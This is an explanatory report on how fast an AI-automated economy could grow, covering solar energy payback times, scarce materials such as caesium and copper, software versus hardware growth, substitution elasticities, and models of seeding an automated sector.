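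*The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that published studies add up the energy used to produce each material and find payback times of around a year for present-day energy systems. Some studies report shorter times because they count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. If a station burns three units of fuel for each unit of electricity, this method triples the panel's counted output. Binder counts only the electricity delivered, which is the right choice for an economy that has no fuel-burning stations to replace.

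A payback time of one year allows growth of at most 1 per year, or a doubling about every eight months. Binder's input-output tables give a tighter limit for a fully electric economy that runs on ordinary solar panels. Its electricity sector has a payback time of 1.6 years, compared with 30 days for today's mix of fuels, partly because factories that burn fuel today would need electricity too. This alone limits growth to 0.64 per year. The other sectors he lists have payback times of about a month or less. Counting every sector's capital, the electric economy can grow at 0.48 per year and double in about 17 months, compared with growth of 1.15 per year with today's fuels. Both growth rates assume workplaces designed without people and leave out build lags and consumption.

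The 0.48 figure is less certain than it looks. An earlier calculation in the same series started from the less efficient economy that grows at 0.79 and gave these rates for different energy sources.

| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | Projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar without batteries | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |

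The more efficient economy grows more slowly on solar power than the less efficient one does on solar without batteries, which is odd, so the two calculations must assume different costs for solar power. A reader objected that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. His later summary, that an electrified economy at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one, is a fair reading of these figures. It also means that switching away from fossil fuels would slow growth far more than declining metal ores would.

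### A solar grid designed to copy itself

Today's solar panels last about 25 years, and most of their material protects them from decades of weather. An economy that doubled every month or two would have little use for that durability. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore designs a whole power system to last one year and take as little energy to build as possible.

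The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of *perovskite*, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared light, which makes the panel a *tandem* cell. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 MJ, which the panel generates in 1.2 days at its average output in a sunny place of 40 watts, counting nights.

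The rest of the system takes longer. The table covers a design that stores power overnight, sends it 1,000 km, and includes extra panels to make up for losses in storage and transmission.

| Part of the system | Energy to build (MJ per watt delivered) | Days to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

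The payback time depends more on the distance between the solar field and the factories than on the panels. It would fall to about four days if the factories stood beside the field and rise to 28 days if they were 3,000 km away.

The ten days also leave out the energy needed to build the factories that make the system. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, takes as much energy to build as goes into 16 days' worth of its aluminium. An economy that grows slowly spreads that cost over years of output. One that grows at rate *g* cannot, because the average age of its capital is only 1/*g*. Adding up 36 production processes, Binder gets a payback time in days of about

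*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*,

where *g* is the growth rate per day. The fastest possible growth is the rate at which *g* equals 1/*T*, about 0.054 per day. The payback time is then almost 19 days and the system doubles in 13.

Adding the time to process materials and build factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. Binder repeats the calculation without storage and without the long power line, and allows delays of up to 12 days each time materials move between steps. The shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. If the factories used as much capital as today's do, the 1,000 km design would need 32 days to double, excluding construction time.

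This bound covers energy alone, so it does not show that chips, robots or the machines that make them could double in a month. If energy were free but everything else still used today's methods, Binder's economy could grow at only about 1.5 per year, doubling every five or six months.

### How much of the design exists

The aluminium smelters and high-voltage aluminium lines that the design needs are ordinary technology. The design also needs solar cells with two perovskite layers. Laboratory versions have turned 28% of the light that reaches them into electricity, but nobody mass-produces them. *The resource demands of multi-terawatt-scale perovskite tandem photovoltaics* (Wagner, Suo and colleagues, 2024) placed them at level 3 on the scale of technological readiness, where level 9 means proven in normal use.

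Binder assumes that a cheap film could survive a year outdoors at about 25% efficiency. The choice of materials makes this harder to achieve. Many of the best perovskite cells use indium, gold or complicated organic compounds, and Wagner and colleagues conclude that manufacturers would have to replace most of these to produce panels on a very large scale. Binder's design instead uses cheaper materials such as zinc oxide, nickel oxide and carbon. This makes its material supply more realistic, but laboratory efficiency records are then weaker evidence of how it would perform.

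Iron-air batteries would store energy by turning rust into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. One of their catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than a year (8,760 hours), but using a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%.

The least tested assumptions are how light the factories could be and how quickly robots could build them. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate both, and the build times came to two or three weeks for most plants and up to five for those that run hottest. One of the plants is a fab for the silicon switches in the power converters. It would be far simpler than a leading-edge chip fab, which takes two to four years to build, but nobody has built a fab of any kind in a few weeks. The ten-day energy payback deserves more confidence than the bound on doubling time, because it adds up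 the energy needed to make many materials. Engineers know those figures fairly well, and an error in one would not change the total much.

### Caesium, tin and copper

Scarce elements limit how far solar power can expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the material this expansion would need with *reserves*, the known deposits that are profitable to mine today. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (TW) of power. The last two columns of the table below follow from Binder's figures.

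| Element | Needed for 18 TW (million tons) | Reserves (million tons) | Power when reserves run out | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 6.3 | 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 6.0 | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 980 | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |

Sunlight also sets a limit, because covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 8.4 doublings from today. By Binder's figures, known copper reserves would run out with less than a fifth of the land covered. His claim that copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most of the land therefore holds only if miners also find and extract the undiscovered copper, and if other industries leave enough copper for the grid.

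Caesium, an ingredient of the perovskite layers, would run short first. In *Cesium*, a US Geological Survey summary, Tuck (2026) also puts reserves at under 200,000 tons and reports that no official production figures exist. Rubidium can replace caesium in many uses but is no easier to get. *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources* finds two groups of caesium deposits, with typical grades of 2.4% and 0.035%. Once the richer deposits ran out, producing a ton of caesium would take about 70 times as much ore.

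The rate of mining is an even more immediate problem. Wagner and colleagues estimate that the world uses at most 50 tons of caesium a year. At that rate, collecting the 60,000 tons for Binder's 18 TW would take 1,200 years. They calculate that making enough tandem panels each year to produce 1 TW in full sun would take 5.6 times today's caesium production. Their estimate of caesium per watt is within a factor of two of Binder's when both are converted to the same units.

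Caesium production is low mainly because few industries want it, so an economy with plenty of robots could mine much more. It could also make tandem cells without caesium. Binder remarks that such designs should be possible, and Wagner and colleagues report that researchers have already made working ones. Iodine, by contrast, has no substitute in perovskite cells. The oceans contain about 90 billion tons of it, but at a concentration so low that extracting it would cost much more than mining does today.

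Replacing panels that last one year would take up a tiny share of production if the number of panels doubled every month. If the number doubled only once a year, because chips or robots limited growth, half of each year's new panels would replace worn-out ones. The economy would then have to recycle the scarce elements or mine twice as much of them as growth alone would require. Wagner and colleagues think solvents could separate most of the layers, but warn that recyclers may not be able to recover the thinnest ones economically.

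### Gold and silver

A reader of Binder's series estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The reader accepted that people would use less of these metals as prices rose, but noted that gold is important in electronics. Binder's table of mining costs doesn't show whether the estimate is right, because it combines gold and silver with iron, which is far more abundant.

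Industry could expand its use of gold for some time without extracting it from common rock. According to Wagner and colleagues, technology uses less than 10% of the gold that miners produce, and central banks hold large stocks. Sending all newly mined gold to industry would supply more than ten times what industry uses now, enough for a little over three doublings. After that, the economy would need richer deposits, gold that has already been mined, or electronics that use less gold.

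Silver supply leaves less room for growth, since solar manufacturers already use about a tenth of world production. *Design considerations for multi-terawatt scale manufacturing of existing and future photovoltaic technologies* tests how far the industry could grow if it used no more than 20% of the 2019 supply of any scarce metal. That limit is sensible for an industry that shares slow-growing mines with others, but too strict for an economy that can build more mines. Solar panels can also use electrodes made of copper, nickel or carbon instead of gold and silver. Neither Binder's calculations nor the solar studies show whether advanced chips could make the same substitutions.

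## When software and skilled labour grow faster than hardware

Adding chips takes months or years, even in an economy with plenty of ore and energy, but a developer can install better software on every existing server within days. Skilled AI labour can therefore grow much faster than the hardware it runs on. How much the extra labour raises output depends on what it has to work with, so ten times as many AI engineers sharing the same lithography machines will not make ten times as many chips.

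### How much work a stock of chips can do

Let *H* be the stock of computing hardware, in operations per second. Let *c* be the number of operations per second that one worker's job takes with the software of some starting year, and let *E* be software efficiency, which is 1 in that year. The amount of skilled AI labour, counted in workers, is then

*L* = *HE*/*c*.

Suppose the chips perform 10^21 operations a second and one person's job takes 10^15 operations a second. The chips then do the work of a million people. If *E* rises from 1 to 2, the same chips do the work of two million.

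When *H* and *E* both grow, AI labour grows each year by the product of their growth factors. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made this point in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, after finding that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. New AI computing capacity now grows about 2.5-fold a year, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that software efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Together, these rates would make AI labour grow about 15-fold a year, doubling every three months, while hardware doubles every nine.

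Ho and colleagues fitted a single scale of ability to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so that models tested on different benchmarks could be compared. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Researchers can use the scale to estimate how much less computation it took to train a newer model than an older one of the same ability.

The factor of 15 overstates the growth in useful work, mainly because the sixfold gain is in training. Cutting the computation needed to train a model to a sixth does not necessarily cut the computation needed to run it by as much. Developers also use efficiency gains to make better models, not just to run more copies of old ones, and many newer models reason at length before they answer. If next year's model does three times as much reasoning per task, *c* triples and the number of AI workers grows fivefold instead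 of 15-fold, though each is more capable.

The efficiency estimate is uncertain. Hernandez and Brown's figures imply a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite their earlier estimate of a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, AI labour would grow about fourfold or sixfold a year, respectively. Both estimates come from computer vision, so they do not rule out a faster pace for today's general-purpose models, but the answer depends heavily on what researchers measure.

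Additional workers are also less useful than earlier ones if the most valuable jobs already have enough people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this to research. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide a problem into useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already billions. The author finds this implausible, but still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though probably a later one.

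### Algorithms and compute

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do.

Part of Kaplan's evidence concerns *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored 127 and 149, with losses of 0.904 and 0.902. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

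Reinforcement learning also uses computation, so equal losses do not show that the gains took no extra hardware. Kaplan's figures are better evidence because they cover training as a whole. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which about 30,000 H100 chips could perform in three months. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has said this includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post notes that the largest models may still have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models.

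Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Gains in software efficiency depend partly on hardware, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and those experiments need chips even if the final training run is modest.

How strongly AI progress depends on hardware is disputed. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than ordinary work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and attributed much of the speedup to AI's help with the research. METR also saw no bottleneck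 that would stop the acceleration. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether chips for experiments were one of them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

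(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, ten times as much research labour on the same chips speeds up progress by a factor of only 3.5. The developer would also need ten times the chips to make progress ten times as fast. Tadepalli's correction depends on how much Anthropic expanded its research computing, but his main result does not depend on this formula.

### How easily one input replaces another

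The *elasticity of substitution*, written *σ*, measures how readily producers replace one input with another. Suppose AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to machines. If producers respond by using 0.5% more labour per machine, *σ* is 0.5, and if they use 2% more, it is 2. If *σ* is zero, producers use inputs in fixed proportions, such as one driver for each lorry.

Let *K* be physical capital and *L* skilled AI labour. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, output is

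*Y* = 1/(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*).

If *K* and *L* are both 1, *Y* is 1. Increasing *L* to 10 while *K* stays at 1 raises output to 1.82, and increasing *L* to 100 raises it to 1.98. Even infinite labour gives only 2, because the term 0.5/*K* remains. Once labour is abundant, *Y* is close to 2*K*, and output can grow only as fast as capital.

The next table shows what happens if capital doubles every year while AI labour grows tenfold. The weights are equal in every case.

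| Year | *K* | *L* | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 1 | Output if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 7.7 | 20 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 15.9 | 89 | 297 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output more than triples in the first year, but by the third year it little more than doubles, as capital does. With an elasticity of 2, labour can largely replace capital, so output grows about eightfold in the third year, approaching labour's tenfold growth. With an elasticity of 1, output grows about 4.5-fold every year.

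In a factory, substituting software and skilled labour for hardware is often easy at first and difficult later. AI engineers who find the causes of defects can get more working chips from the same fab without any new machines. But if 60% of its chips work today, eliminating every defect can raise output by only two thirds. Better maintenance can also keep a machine running longer, up to the limit of 168 hours a week. Over a longer period, engineers can redesign the machine, which makes substitution easier again.

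Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States between 0.45 and 0.87. If the two have equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies output by 1.8 at the lower end of this range and by just over 100 at the upper end. At an elasticity of 0.5, the multiple is 2 with equal weights but 3.3 if capital has a weight of 0.3, which is close to its share of income. The estimates describe how firms substituted between machines and human workers as the ratio between them changed gradually, so they are weak evidence about an economy with a thousand AI engineers for every engineer today.

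### The argument that hardware holds back growth

Some people expect hardware to limit growth however abundant AI labour becomes. They argue that output requires hardware (including machines and power plants as well as chips), that hardware grows more slowly than AI labour, and that AI labour cannot speed up hardware production enough to change this. If all three claims are true, output eventually grows no faster than hardware.

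Output can require hardware and still expand enormously, as the hundredfold ceiling above illustrates. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a post by an engineer who builds AI systems, adds that richer people spend more of their money on goods that are valuable for their weight, such as medical devices. For these goods, design and coordination may be harder than physical production, so AI labour could add a great deal of value without much more material. This argument is good when applied to the value of total output but less convincing for self-reproduction, because an economy that copies its own capital needs more tons of steel and more working chips, and clever design can replace only some of them.

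Hardware may grow more slowly than AI labour and still grow faster than any past economy. Erdil and Besiroglu set their threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. They find that physical capital would prevent such growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and has briefly reached about 15%, so the 30% threshold is about double its best pace. The engineer cites similar records, with South Korea's capital stock growing by about 13% a year at the peak of its boom and China's electricity production by about 14% a year from 2004 to 2007.

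Even economies with human workers have expanded their capital quickly, but the fastest in these records reached only half the threshold. These countries could also import machines and copy methods from richer ones, which the world as a whole cannot do. Build lags are a smaller problem at 30% annual growth than at the rates Binder considers. The economy expands by about 70% during a two-year wait, so builders do not have to plan for an economy many times its current size.

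The premise that AI labour cannot do much to speed up hardware production is the weakest of the three, because building machines takes skilled labour. The engineer's example is a medical MRI scanner, which can cost over $1 million. Making its superconducting magnet takes specialised equipment that manufacturers build in small numbers, so the price of each unit has to cover a lot of engineers' time. The engineer got this cost breakdown from an AI model and does not trust its exact figures, but the same reasoning applies to EUV lithography machines, of which ASML sold only 48 in 2025. If skilled labour cost almost nothing, such machines would be much cheaper, and a given investment would buy more of them.

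Binder's calculation suggests that the American economy could grow at 0.61 per year with free labour, current running hours and no build lags, compared with about 0.02 for a typical rich economy. Labour is therefore a very large part of what slows capital growth today, though growth beyond 0.61 would require longer running hours or better methods.

Even the example with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a reason to question this premise. Output in that example includes new machines, so if unlimited AI labour doubles output per machine, it doubles *A* in the formula *g* = *sA* − *d*. With half of output reinvested and 10% of machines wearing out each year, raising *A* from 1 to 2 raises growth from 0.4 to 0.9 per year. Output still ends up growing at the same rate as hardware, as in the bottleneck argument, but hardware now grows more than twice as fast.

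The argument is strongest where extra labour cannot raise the output of existing machines and engineers have no quick way to build more. Leading-edge chipmaking may be such a case for several years, because its fabs already run almost automatically and few companies make its machines. The argument is hard to extend to the whole economy for decades, because the limit would have to hold while a very large number of AI engineers kept trying to get around it.

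### Models of an economy that can multiply its workers

The economist Jakub Growiec has developed a framework that divides the inputs to production into hardware and software. *Hardware* performs physical actions, so it includes human muscles as well as machines. *Software* provides the instructions, so it includes human thinking as well as computer programs. Making anything takes both, and neither can easily replace the other. But machines can replace muscles, and good enough programs can replace human thinking.

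Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use this approach to describe growth once machines can do every essential task. Until then, people and machines are complements, and growth depends on making people more productive. Afterwards, they are substitutes, and growth comes from accumulating computers and robots. They expect output growth to rise towards the historical pace of Moore's law, which they put at 20% to 30% a year, but not to match the much faster growth of frontier training compute and algorithmic efficiency. This agrees with the example in which output grows in line with hardware even though AI labour is abundant.

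Their model cannot test whether factories or power plants would hold growth back, because they assume there is enough energy and other equipment for the computers. Their figure of 20% to 30% also comes from a period when people did the work and chips were improving. An automated economy might build computers and robots faster than that, or more slowly if chips stopped improving.

Growiec and Prettner also show why two kinds of substitution are easy to confuse. The first is between capital and human labour. If capital cannot easily replace human labour, accumulating capital alone does not sustain growth, because there are too few people to use it. Growth can continue without perfect replacement if the elasticity of substitution is high enough, somewhere above 1. The second kind, measured by the elasticity in the earlier table, is between AI labour and the machines it works with. An economy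 can stop depending on people and still have too few machines for its AI workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for explosive growth. Output in their model is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3,

where *L* counts human and AI workers, *K* is other capital and *A* is a fixed level of technology. This is a production function with an elasticity of 1. The economy saves a share *s* of its output and divides it between AI workers and other capital. With American figures for the labour force and capital stock, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7).

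Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing to match a human brain costs about $15,000, using the same figure as Binder for the amount required. At that cost, saving 20% of output would be enough for explosive growth, and Western countries have saved at about that rate in the past. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, the cost rises tenfold and the economy would have to save all its output. They accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely at the prices when they wrote, but they expect computing to become cheaper. Their estimate leaves out the cost of robots and the possibility that heavy demand would raise chip prices.

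An elasticity of 1 is a generous assumption, but it matters less here than in the table, where labour grows far more than capital because its growth takes no investment. In a real economy, companies with AI workers idle for lack of equipment would respond by buying fewer chips and more machines. They could not turn an existing chip fab into a steel mill, though, so the adjustment would still take as long as building the mill.

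Automated research could make growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling all research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%, because new ideas become harder to find. Growth then accelerates if doubling all the physical inputs alone raises output by more than about 60%. In Hanson's model, doubling them raises output by about 70%, so adding automated research would be enough to accelerate growth even though land or some other input is limited. The margin is small, and nobody has measured returns to scale in an automated economy.

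After comparing many models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. If they are right, growth in physical capital matters more than rapid progress in software, at least until better software helps build the machines.

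### Tasks that people still do

Full automation may arrive late or never, and until then people may be the scarcest input. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with many equally important tasks. AI does some of them so cheaply that their output is effectively unlimited, and people move to the rest. If a fraction *f* of tasks remains human, output rises by a factor of 1/*f*^2 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. One factor of 1/*f* comes from the same people concentrating on fewer tasks, and the other from the automated tasks no longer limiting output.

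The table compares this with the case in which no task can substitute for another.

| Tasks automated | Output if *σ* = 0 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The same elasticity of 0.5 allows a hundredfold gain here but only a doubling in the earlier example with infinite labour, because the remaining tasks have a combined weight of 10% rather than 50% and people can move to them from other jobs. Physical capital is much harder to reassign to other tasks; a stamping press that AI has made unnecessary, for example, cannot print circuits on a wafer.

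Most of the gain comes as automation nears completion, so economists who expect automation to remain partial predict small effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI can affect about a fifth of the work in the American economy. He expects companies to find it profitable to automate about 23% of that fifth within ten years, which is 4.6% of all work. If costs in these tasks fall by about 14%, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade.

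Acemoglu calculates the gain from each task by multiplying its share of costs by the savings, which is roughly right for small changes. His result is small because so few tasks change and people go on doing the others as before, so it does not apply to full automation. Growiec and Prettner add that this reasoning also fails when AI does research, because each discovery can lead to more automation.

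Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August and takes part in more than 90% of it. The 26% share is far above 4.6%, but it describes software research at one of the companies best placed to automate it. By the formula for an elasticity of 0.5, fully automating 26% of the tasks would raise output by a factor of 1.8. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to check what it does. According to a comment on the engineer's post, AI wrote 30% of Google's code at the time, but engineers produced software only 10% faster because deciding what to build and judging the result took much of their time.

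Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls such tasks *weak links*. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and one task accounts for 2% of costs, making that task free and unlimited raises output by only about 2%, all else equal. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly, because output still depends on the tasks that people do. Their model relies on the history of the American economy, in which each wave of automation left plenty of work for people. It is therefore a better guide to gradual automation than to AI that can learn nearly any job within a few years.

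The speed of automation is also decisive in the most optimistic of these models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects research on software, hardware and other technologies, so progress in one field helps the others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads within six years to a *singularity*, a point at which output becomes infinite.

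The table shows that the 5% would raise output by at most about 10%, so it cannot produce this result directly. The acceleration comes from discoveries that build on one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Speed matters because, under the formula for human tasks, the ceiling on output quadruples each time the fraction of human tasks halves, and it stops rising if automation stops.

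Output cannot become infinite, so the six-year figure is best read as the time in which growth could become extremely fast under the model's assumptions. Six years is short for building hardware. A leading-edge fab takes two to four years, which leaves time for one to three rounds of construction, each using machines from the round before. The number of AI workers late in the acceleration would therefore depend heavily on fabs started near its beginning. Erdil and Besiroglu raise a similar problem with their own hundredfold gain, which assumes unlimited AI labour for every automated task. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Chips have multiplied since then, but the economy at the bottom of the table would need far more of them than exist today,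 along with machines for all those workers to use.

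## Starting with resources from the existing economy

AI workers can produce nothing without capital, however fast their sector could grow in principle, so today's factories and workers have to build the first automated mines, power plants and robot factories. NASA's lunar seed factory would have come from Earth for the same reason.

Taking initial capital from others is absorption, but it doesn't make a sector permanently dependent on them. If outside supplies stop, a sector with full closure keeps growing, while one with partial closure eventually stops growing.

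### A model of seeding

Suppose investors spend part of the economy's output each year on building a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Let *Y* be the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant, and let *f* be the share that goes to the new sector. The new sector's capital, *K*, grows at the Von Neumann rate *g* from its own production and also receives *fY* a year from outside, so

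d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*.

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K*(*t*) = (*fY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1).

At first, almost all the sector's new capital comes from outside. Its own production, *gK*, equals the outside contribution, *fY*, after exactly one doubling time, whatever the value of *f*. If *g* is 0.6 per year, that takes about 14 months. From then on, the sector makes most of its new capital itself, and its growth rate falls towards *g* as the outside contribution becomes relatively small. A larger *f* gives the sector more capital at every date but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

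The new sector's output matches that of the old economy when *K* equals *κY*, where *κ* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gκ*/*f*).

The table shows this date in years if *κ* is 3, a round figure for the American economy.

| Growth rate *g* (per year) | *f* = 13% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
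| 0.6 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

Because *f* is inside a logarithm, large changes in it have modest effects. Halving *f* halves the new sector's capital at any given time, which puts the sector about one doubling behind. At a growth rate of 0.6, halving *f* from 13% to 6.5% delays the date by about 13 months.

Binder uses the same model in the second part of his series. He finds that the economy doubles in about five years if *f* is 13% and in about twelve if it is 0.1%, close to the 4.5 and 12.5 years in the table. Dividing *f* by 130 delays the doubling by about 4.9/*g* years, so the seven-year gap between his results implies a growth rate *g* of about 0.7, within the range of his estimates for an automated economy.

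The 13% is the share of American output that private investors put into physical capital, including housing. Binder treats it as a rough upper limit because the rest of the economy mostly makes consumer goods and services that a robot factory cannot use. But much of this private investment replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If all of it went to the new sector, the old economy would start to shrink, so assuming constant *Y* is optimistic at the top of the range.

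In the model, a sector with full closure also depends little on early outside help. With *f* at 13% and *g* at 0.6, outsiders have supplied about a fifth of the new sector's capital by the time its output matches theirs. If they stopped all deliveries after two years, the sector would catch up after 5.0 years instead of 4.5.

At the other end of the range, the twelve-year figure is based on the assumption that a tiny sector could grow as efficiently as a large one. But 0.1% of American output is about $30 billion a year, little more than the cost of one leading-edge fab. A sector that small could not have its own chip industry and would have to trade for chips and machine tools until it was much larger.

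### How the mix of industries changes

The seeding model treats capital as a single good, but much of what the American economy makes is not what rapid growth requires. The economy has plenty of shops, hospitals and houses but too few machinery factories. Binder therefore calculates how quickly the whole economy could change its mix of industries, using 71 sectors because the full 398 would make the problem too slow to solve.

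He imagines a planner who decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. New capital can come only from the output left after the planner has supplied materials, replaced worn-out equipment and provided households with everything they consume today. Net exports stay fixed, and the planner can leave a factory idle if its product isn't worth the materials.

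According to the *turnpike theorem*, which Binder takes from Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow (1958), the economy's intended final product, such as electricity or shoes, makes little difference to the planner's best choices if the planner looks far enough ahead. The planner should first move the economy towards its fastest-growing mix of industries, let it grow with that mix, and switch to the desired product near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey does best to go out of the way to reach a motorway and leave it only near the destination.

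This lets Binder calculate one path without guessing what an automated economy would want. However, the theorem describes the best path for a planner with a distant goal. A government that wanted as many weapons as possible within two years might do better to build weapons factories straight away. The dates come from solving the model, not from the theorem.

Binder tracks energy production (the output of utilities) because every industry uses energy and utilities are the slowest to expand of the industries that matter for growth. The table shows how many years energy production takes to reach multiples of today's level, assuming no build lags. The last column shows the doubling time at the maximum growth rate in the 71-sector model.

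| Conditions | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | Long-run doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current running hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing, current running hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Robots and computing, emergency running hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The first doubling takes more than twice as long as the third in every row, because the economy spends the early years building industries that later speed up everything else. Longer running hours save about two years on the first doubling by increasing output from existing machines. The cost of robots and computing adds only a few months.

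Machinery and primary metals double within months. These industries are very small compared with what a fast-growing economy needs, so the planner can double them with a small part of the economy's spare output. They also supply the equipment for all the other industries, so they are the most useful to invest in first. Energy production is much harder to double because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital relative to their output, while construction falls between the two.

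Build lags and ordinary saving rates lengthen the transition considerably. The next table assumes emergency running hours and the same build lag for every industry. It also assumes that households never consume less than they do today. The saving rate is the largest share of its output that the economy can invest.

| Saving rate | Build lag | First doubling of energy (years) | Next doubling (years) |
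|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 3.3 |

In his magazine article, Binder says energy output would first double in about four years and then again in another two, which is close to the case with 50% saving and a half-year lag. In the series, he describes the second doubling in that case, which takes 2.3 years, as approaching the maximum rate. That growth is still well below the maximum, because an economy with build lags that reinvested everything could double in about 14 months. If later doublings took between 20 months and two years, energy output would be 13 to 16 times today's level after a decade.

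In the early years, saving more than about 70% of output does not help, because the industries that make capital goods have too little of the right equipment and cannot expand fast enough to turn the extra resources into machines. In the long run, however, saving matters a great deal.

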